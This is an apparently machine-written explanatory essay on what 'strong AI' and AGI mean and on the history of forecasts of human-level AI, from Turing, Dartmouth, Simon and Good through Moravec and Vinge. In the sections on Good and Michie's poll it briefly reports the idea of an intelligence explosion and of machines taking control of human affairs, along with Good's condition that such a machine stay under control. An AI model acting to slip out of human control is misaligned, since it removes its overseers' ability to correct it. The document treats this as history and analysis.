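# Strong AI: what human-level machine intelligence means, when it was forecast to arrive, and whether it is the century's most consequential technology

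## What strong AI means and what was claimed for it

Strong AI is machine intelligence at or above the human level across the range of human abilities. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the "advent of strong AI is the most important transformation this century will see" and called it "comparable in importance to the advent of biology itself".

Kurzweil expected three technological revolutions in the twenty-first century: genetics, nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) and robotics, or GNR. He thought the R a little misleading, because it really stood for strong AI. Other writers stressed robots because intelligence seems to need a body to affect the world, but Kurzweil believed that a sufficient intelligence would find or build one. He expected strong AI around 2029, a year he calculated mainly from trends in computing power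 and brain scanning.

The claim contains a definition, a date and a ranking. The date and the ranking can be right or wrong independently of each other. Machines might reach the human level in 2070 and still be the most important thing to happen this century, or they might reach it in 2029 and change less than electricity did. Checking either the date or the ranking requires a settled definition, and Kurzweil did not use one consistently.

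### Kurzweil's two thresholds

When Kurzweil introduces the term "strong AI", he defines it as "artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence". Later in the same chapter, he describes a cartoon in which a man writes signs naming the things only people can do. He thinks the hardest of these for machines to master are reviewing a film, holding a press conference and translating speech. Once machines can do them, he says, the world will have "Turing-level machines" and the era of strong AI will have started. "Turing-level" refers to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil instead defined strong AI as "artificial intelligence at the human level".

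He argued that a machine that matched people would soon surpass them, because machines can copy what they learn to one another, remember exactly, pool their processors and work at their peak all the time. On that view, the difference between "matches" and "exceeds" matters little.

Kurzweil did not expect rapid self-improvement to begin as soon as a machine passed the Turing test. He compares such a machine to an average educated person and imagines asking a hundred such people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. He concludes that they would not get far and would probably have trouble building a simple computer. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, so he argues that rapid self-improvement has to wait for machines that match them. He therefore expected the 2030s to be a period of consolidation and put the enormous expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s.

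The 2029 date applies to the lower threshold, but much of the importance comes from what happens above the higher one. Two people could examine the same machine in 2029 and disagree about whether Kurzweil was right because one was judging it by "Turing-level" and the other by "exceeds human intelligence". A machine that reaches the lower threshold on time would be only weak evidence that the transformation he ranked so highly is coming too.

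### Searle's strong AI

The philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase differently in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which distinguished two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. On the weak view, a computer is a useful tool for stating and testing hypotheses about thought. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", in the sense that it literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. Strong AI as Searle defined it is a philosophical thesis rather than a technology that could arrive by a given date.

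Searle thought the thesis false, and argued against it by imagining himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People pass in sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by shape alone. He follows the rules and passes symbols back out. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he sends out answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. He has done everything that a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. An objection he calls the systems reply holds that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no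 Chinese. Philosophers disagree about whether this answer succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a counter-example from Cole, who imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and understands only Chinese. Together they could still produce a person who understands English and no Chinese, so intuitions about what a component understands may be a poor guide to what its work produces.

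A machine could be strong in Kurzweil's sense and not in Searle's, or the reverse. Searle argued that the man in the room would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding any of it. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a customer who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. If the program literally understood the story, as its admirers claimed, then strong AI in Searle's sense already existed in the 1970s, in a program far below the human level at almost everything. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. He denied only that a program could produce thought by itself.

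### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Kurzweil contrasted strong AI with narrow AI, which he defined as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence "for specific tasks". His examples from 2005 include programs that read electrocardiograms, route phone calls and land aircraft. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks, not the level of skill, so a pocket calculator is narrow even though it is better at arithmetic than anyone alive.

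Most people now call the broad kind artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland who was worried about arms races. He described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that armies and factories could use wherever they would otherwise need a human mind. By his standard, a system that could run a mine or plan a battle in place of a person qualified whether or not it resembled a brain.

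The term spread from a later, separate coinage. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and needed a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He had considered Kurzweil's "strong AI" but disliked it because philosophers already used the phrase in Searle's sense, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. He admits that "general" is also imperfect, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

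Superintelligence is a much higher standard. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the ablest people "in practically every field", from science to social skills and wisdom. Kurzweil's "exceeds human intelligence" falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

In practice, people blur these terms. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, 2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or consciousness. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate scales. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. By his definition, which is not what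 most people understand by the term, AGI arrived several years ago.

### What "human level" leaves open

Kurzweil himself saw that "human-level" is ambiguous, asking whether a human level of composing music means Beethoven's or the average person's. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes much further, arguing that people differ so widely in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools that the phrase has no fixed reference point. It adds that people are not general problem-solvers anyway, since they fail at sums any computer can do. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That may be right for theory, but forecasters don't need a theoretical definition. They can make a rough comparison usable by naming the people, the tasks and the conditions, but different forecasters name different ones.

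Would the following hypothetical office service count as strong AI? It takes in work as text and sends back finished work, using forty separate models, each built for one family of tasks, and a dispatcher program that chooses among them. On nearly every desk job, its results match those of a worker of median skill in the profession. It has no body, and it charges $300 for work that a person does in an hour for $60. It botches one job in twenty, while a careful person botches one in a hundred.

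The office service counts as human-level if it is compared with the typical worker, but not if it is compared with an expert. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises a Google DeepMind scheme that measures systems against skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The office service is only Competent. Even that is a fairly demanding standard, because the median accountant is far better at accounting than the median adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares the machine with one well-educated individual and explicitly not with the combined knowledge of all such people. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed a stricter standard, a version of the Turing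 test in which the machine has to pass for an elite scientist, with a judge from the same field. Kurzweil expected machines to manage this in some disciplines around 2029 and in all of them only later.

**Definitions differ on whether human-level intelligence includes physical work.** If the standard includes nursing and plumbing, the office service fails it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the DeepMind scheme treats physical ability as adding to a system's generality but doesn't require it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition that omits tasks like walking is not general. Kurzweil rejected the emphasis on bodies, but he also thought physical skill was a fundamental part of intelligence,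 and noted that the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, holds more than half of the brain's neurons.

Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to be a network of computers, so forty models and a dispatcher could in principle qualify. But *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) warns that a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting a definition based on breadth of tasks without serving its purpose. One way to check is to send the service a job that belongs to none of its forty families. A new employee would start learning the job, but the service, as described, would not. Real tests raise a similar question about what counts as part of a system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of exploring unfamiliar environments with standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that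 preserved its reasoning between requests.

**Cost and reliability.** Surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the service is too expensive to qualify. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) collects several other definitions, including one from the psychologist Gary Marcus that requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The service is too unreliable to meet that one. Price shows most clearly how a definition changes a forecast date. Suppose the service's price halves every year and must fall to a fifth of its current level to compete with a person. Since log₂ 5 is about 2.3, that takes a little over two years. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about the service would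 therefore give dates more than two years apart if only one of them counts cost.

**Behaviour or understanding.** Searle's question is whether the service understands its work, which customers could not tell from what they receive. Most people who define AGI set this question aside. Gubrud wrote that his systems need not be "conscious", and the DeepMind scheme is based on capabilities, not the processes behind them. This seems the right decision for a dated forecast, because someone eventually has to observe whether it came true.

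### How to read a forecast

A timeline forecast gives either a date when AI will reach a stated level or a probability for each possible date. Kurzweil's "around 2029" gives only an approximate date, so it doesn't show how surprised he would be if it happened in 2026 or 2045. Later forecasters more often give probabilities. Here are two invented forecasts that use the same definition of strong AI.

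| Arrival by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 10% | 1% |
| 2035 | 30% | 15% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 70% | 95% |
| 2100 | 90% | 99% |

The figures are cumulative. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2035 and 50% by 2040, which implies a 20% chance between those dates. The remaining 10% at the bottom of A's column covers arrival after 2100 and the possibility that it never happens.

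Both forecasters have a median date of 2040, the year by which each thinks strong AI is as likely as not to have arrived. But A thinks arrival by 2030 is ten times as likely as B does, which matters to anyone deciding what to prepare for now. A median is also not a prediction that the event will happen in that year. If strong AI arrived in 2055, that would be consistent with A's forecast, which gave a 30% chance that it would arrive after 2050 or never, but B would have been badly overconfident.

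Medians also move as time passes. Suppose 2035 ends and strong AI has not arrived. Forecaster A must drop the 30% assigned to the years through 2035 and rescale the other 70%. If F(t) is A's original probability of arrival by year t, the new probability is (F(t) − 0.30) / 0.70. This reaches one half where F(t) is 0.65, which falls in the late 2040s if the probability rises evenly between 2040 and 2050. A's median has moved about seven years later, although A has learned only that strong AI has not arrived yet.

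The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two sound close to equivalent, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, but the medians are 69 years apart. Framing a single definition differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions account for all the disagreement, however. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

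## 1950 to 1979: the first tests and the first dated forecasts

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first famous forecast of machine intelligence and proposed a way to check it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, sends them typed questions and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which gives the usual modern version of the Turing test.

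Typing keeps looks, voice and strength out of the contest, but the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet.

Turing expected that in about fifty years, around 2000, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game well. An average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would have to fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would succeed 50 per cent of the time, because the interrogator would be guessing.

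This falls well short of a forecast of strong AI. Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date. He also forecast that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

Turing based his numbers on a rough estimate of the brain's storage capacity. He put it between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, leaned towards the low end, and supposed that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He estimated that the game would need about a billion digits, roughly 6,000 times the 165,000 held by the computer he used at Manchester. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, so the main problem was writing the program. He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working every day for fifty years could write about 1.1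 billion, if they discarded nothing. This calculation makes fifty years look feasible, but it doesn't explain why he chose that figure. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He also wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

By 2000 an ordinary desktop computer had more storage than Turing had specified, but no program had met his standard. Language models have since passed versions of his test.

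### Dartmouth and the ten-year predictions

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) shared Turing's view that programs were the bottleneck. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name, they asked for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in one summer. They conceded that computers might be too small and slow for many higher functions of the brain, but said the major obstacle was their own inability to write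 good enough programs.

According to Kube-Dojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, the only substantial working demonstration at the meeting was Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought partway through. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call the proposal wildly inaccurate but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955. Its four organisers had built computers, theories and working models, and they had a record of breaking hard problems into simple ones. Their mistake was to assume they could completely formalise a concept that they understood informally and could partly formalise. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the plan assumed a lot about hardware. The IBM 701, a leading machine of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who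 expected it to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

Simon and Newell were bolder and gave dates. On 14 November 1957, Simon delivered the talk that became *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It was about heuristics, rules of thumb for problems that no practical step-by-step procedure can solve. Simon and Newell believed they had the elements of a theory of how people solve such problems, and a few programs to support it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions, all due by late 1967.

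The first was that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1968 the best programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an online catalogue of AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The second was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Programs of the period proved elementary ones. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) admired a program's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image, but the theorem was already in Euclid.

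The third prediction, that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by a computer, is hard to score because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics or how many. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon reported that one competent judge found the result interesting. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would be expressed through computer programs. Psychologists borrowed ideas from computing, but in 1967 most of their theories were still not expressed through programs.

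Simon also told his audience that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This forecast of strong AI was the only claim in the talk without a date.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Soon afterwards, Simon forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". The forecast is usually dated to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and dates it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 on the usual dating.

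Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, the standard used in surveys of researchers. Simon also says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so if a machine is ten times as good as a person at accounts and only slightly better at digging, it can make sense to leave the digging to the person. Simon therefore didn't expect machines to replace everybody, but he still claimed that they would be technically able to do all the work, and they weren't by either date. The commercial successes of the early 1980s were expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of the best known, R1, only configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation,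 and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By 1997 a machine could beat the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation or do most office jobs.

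In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a much more extreme forecast to Minsky, who denied making it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months of that, its powers would be "incalculable". No such machine existed by 1978. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was describing, and called Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

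Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could trace that remark back only to 1981, so it doesn't establish what Minsky thought in 1970. It is fairer to judge him by the 1967 forecast, because he published it himself.

### Good's last invention

Unlike these forecasters, Good explained at some length why human-level machines would matter more than other inventions. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

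1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.
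5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".

To the last step Good added a condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good made the first full argument for ranking machine intelligence above every other technology. Turing had reached a similar conclusion in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good went further by explaining why this invention should differ from others. A steam engine can power the factory that makes a better steam engine, but somebody still has to think of the improvement. Good's machine would think of the improvements itself, and it would work on other subjects too. In his 1962 essay, he expected medicine to make giant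 strides every month.

The second and third steps follow almost automatically from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual work must beat them at design. The fourth step also requires that greater intelligence keeps producing better designs and that the gains don't dwindle. Suppose that, on some scale of ability, the first machine designs a successor 10 points better than itself, and that each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The improvements are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 20. If each improvement is at least as large as the last, the total has no limit. Good's definition doesn't determine which of these would happen, or how long each generation would take, which matters if designers have to wait for factories and experiments.

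In the 1962 essay, Good allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and turn out "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating and writing uninspired poetry. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business can when it grows too large. He considered it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but this was a guess, and the argument depends on it.

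His threshold was also far higher than Turing's. A machine that fools a third of its judges for five minutes, or does office work as well as the average clerk, is no better at designing computers than the people who design them. For the same reason, Kurzweil later separated passing the Turing test from the start of rapid self-improvement.

Good's dates moved repeatedly. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his guess was 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. His argument for the machine's importance doesn't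 depend on any of these dates, so the missed forecasts don't refute it, and nothing that happened before 2000 tested it.

### Michie's poll

Simon, Minsky and Good look more typical than they were because they are easy to quote. Most early papers on AI gave no forecast of when machines would reach the human level, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about it. Some well-informed people were openly cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1961 that tasks like recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider passed on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps fifteen years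 for people and computers to work as partners, but that it might be ten or 500.

The best evidence on wider opinion is a poll from 1972. Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Muehlhauser gives the figures for when they expected computers with adult human intelligence:

| Expected arrival | Share of answers |
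|---|---:|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

Nearly three-quarters of respondents therefore rejected a timetable like Simon's. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022, but notes that respondents seem to have had only about five options, so some who chose fifty may have been thinking of thirty-five. The same page lists 63 respondents and only eleven other known forecasts from before 1980, so judging the period by its individual forecasts means relying on a small, outspoken minority.

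The poll is weak evidence of earlier opinion because by 1972 the field had already had some public disappointments. In 1966 an American advisory committee had reported that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text, and that none was in immediate prospect. The poll shows that the optimists didn't speak for the field in 1972, but they may have been less isolated in 1958.

The survey also included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial, so people have disagreed about how much the technology would matter for nearly as long as they have disagreed about when it would arrive.

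### Why the forecasts failed

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had explained in advance why the optimists would be disappointed. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he compared AI to alchemy and described a recurring pattern of early success, followed by grand claims and then unexpected difficulties. Researchers treated a program that worked on a simple problem as the first step along a continuous path to general intelligence, although it would be one only if the same method kept working as the problems got harder. By 1982 *Fortune* magazine was calling this mistake the "first-step fallacy".

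Early translation projects assumed that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. Michie uses a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd to show why it can't. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. The first ends "because they feared violence" and the second "because they advocated revolution". Readers see at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second, although the grammar is identical. They rely on knowledge of councils, protests and politics that a bigger dictionary or better grammar rules would not have given a machine.

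Researchers also misjudged which problems were hard. Many early ones believed that understanding chess fully would mean understanding human thought, because clever people find chess difficult. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back was a masterpiece, but Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine. Simple equations describe a spacecraft's path, whereas on the way to the shop the stairs may be blocked or the front door locked.

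Muehlhauser concludes that Dreyfus was largely right, as do Armstrong and colleagues, even though Dreyfus had no background in computing. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented him, partly because he was so rude about their work. He also overstated his case. He often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser notes, he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s, a narrower claim that has held up much better.

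The mathematician James Lighthill identified a more specific obstacle in a 1973 report for the Science Research Council, a British funding agency. Many AI programs worked by searching through sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. If there are *b* options at each step, a program that looks *d* steps ahead has to consider *b*ᵈ sequences. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. The table shows how long a machine that checked a million sequences a second, far faster than any chess computer of the time, would take to check every sequence.

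| Moves ahead, counting both sides | Sequences | Time needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead in the same time, so a real success on a small problem could mislead. A program that handled four steps in seconds needed a different method to handle ten, though it seemed to need only a better machine.

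Lighthill's report helped persuade the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Michie, who led AI work at Edinburgh, agreed that the combinatorial explosion was an obstacle and called it the "natural enemy" of everyone in the field. But he did not think it was fatal, because knowledge could replace search. DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, had to choose among more than 11 million possible structures for one ether. Its stored rules of chemistry and readings from one instrument cut these to 22,366, and readings from a second instrument left only one. For some classes of compound, it did better than chemists with doctorates.

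Michie's other example is the puzzle of covering a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed. There are 62 squares left and 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. Trial and error takes far too long. But the missing corners are the same colour, and every domino covers one white square and one black, so the task is impossible and no search is necessary. People had to supply that insight, just as they had to supply DENDRAL's chemistry. Michie said that learning general rules from examples was the most interesting ability and the one researchers understood least. Without it, every new subject meant more work for human experts, so a collection of successful programs did not amount to a general one.

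### Right direction, wrong dates

The early forecasters were partly right. Machines did eventually win at chess, and Conversable Economist grants that Simon and Newell's predictions may have been premature rather than simply mistaken. Turing and Good also anticipated methods used in today's language models, which are large artificial neural networks that learn from examples. Turing wanted to teach a machine instead of writing out everything it knew, and Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

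This defence works better for the possibility of strong AI than for the forecasts. A prediction that something will happen eventually can never be proved wrong, and these claims were useful for planning only because they gave dates. The delay also changed what the milestones meant. Simon's generation cared about chess because they thought it would reveal the general principles of intelligence. But Deep Blue was a narrow machine that won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and its victory brought general intelligence little closer.

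In an April 1972 letter to Michie, now in the Stanford archive SAILDART (1972), McCarthy wrote that programs more intelligent than humans in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. His position was more defensible than Simon's, but it was almost useless to a government or company trying to plan.

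Few experts offered dates in the years that followed. Muehlhauser reviewed a search for published individual forecasts of human-level AI, which found only three between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one. Both made their forecasts by extrapolating trends in computing power to the point where machines would match the brain.

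## 1988 to 2011: dates calculated from computing power

Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil all took their dates from the falling price of computing. If a fixed sum buys P calculations per second today, a human brain does B, and the amount that the sum buys doubles every D years, then a machine at that price will match the brain after:

years to wait = D × log₂(B / P)

Suppose $1,000 buys a thousandth of a brain's computing capacity, and the capacity it buys doubles every 18 months. It would then take about ten doublings, or fifteen years, for $1,000 to buy the capacity of a whole brain.

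This gives a date only for the hardware. To predict strong AI from that date, a forecaster also has to argue that somebody will have the right software by then or soon afterwards. Most of the objections were about the software argument.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to give a computer stereo vision and found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. His adviser, McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough. Moravec tried to work out how far short they fell.

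His best-known estimate starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, and processes about ten images per second. That makes ten million detections per second.
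2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic millimetre as the retina, and that programs can imitate reasoning as efficiently as they imitate edge detection. The result also depends on scaling by volume. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have produced an answer a hundred times smaller.

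Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal, the estimate would be right if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this plausible, but nobody had measured it, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

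By 1998 an individual AI program typically had about 500 MIPS to run on. It needed 200,000 times as much, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the late 1990s. At these rates, programs would have enough power in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec forecast that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030.

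He had been making such forecasts for more than twenty years, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how they had changed:

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
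| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates assumed a national effort on the scale of the Apollo programme or the weapons laboratories, which never came. Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the assumed price of a machine to match it tenfold, so each dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing. His date barely moved because new data showed computer prices falling faster than he had allowed for, which happened to offset the increase.

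On software, he argued that abilities in computer vision had arrived with computing power. Following a white line took 1 MIPS, and following a road took 100 MIPS. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers had been stuck at around 1 MIPS because they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In his view, the early forecasters failed mainly because their machines had only the computing power of an insect.

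The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in Hanson and Moravec (1998). If progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, he wrote, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. A cluster built at Virginia Tech also casts doubt on the claim that hardware was the main thing missing. In 2004 it linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, and passed 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain, but nobody was close to making it think. Moravec could reply that such machines were not available for robotics, but hardware that matched his estimate for the brain was plainly not enough without years of work on it.

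### Vinge's window

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, relied on the same hardware trend and cited Moravec for it. He knew that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

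Vinge's forecast set a higher threshold than Moravec's. Like Good, he was interested in the moment when something more intelligent than people took over the work of invention. He called it the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would stop working at that point. He allowed for several ways of reaching it, including computer networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the brain. A sufficiently enhanced person could therefore fulfil his forecast without strong AI.

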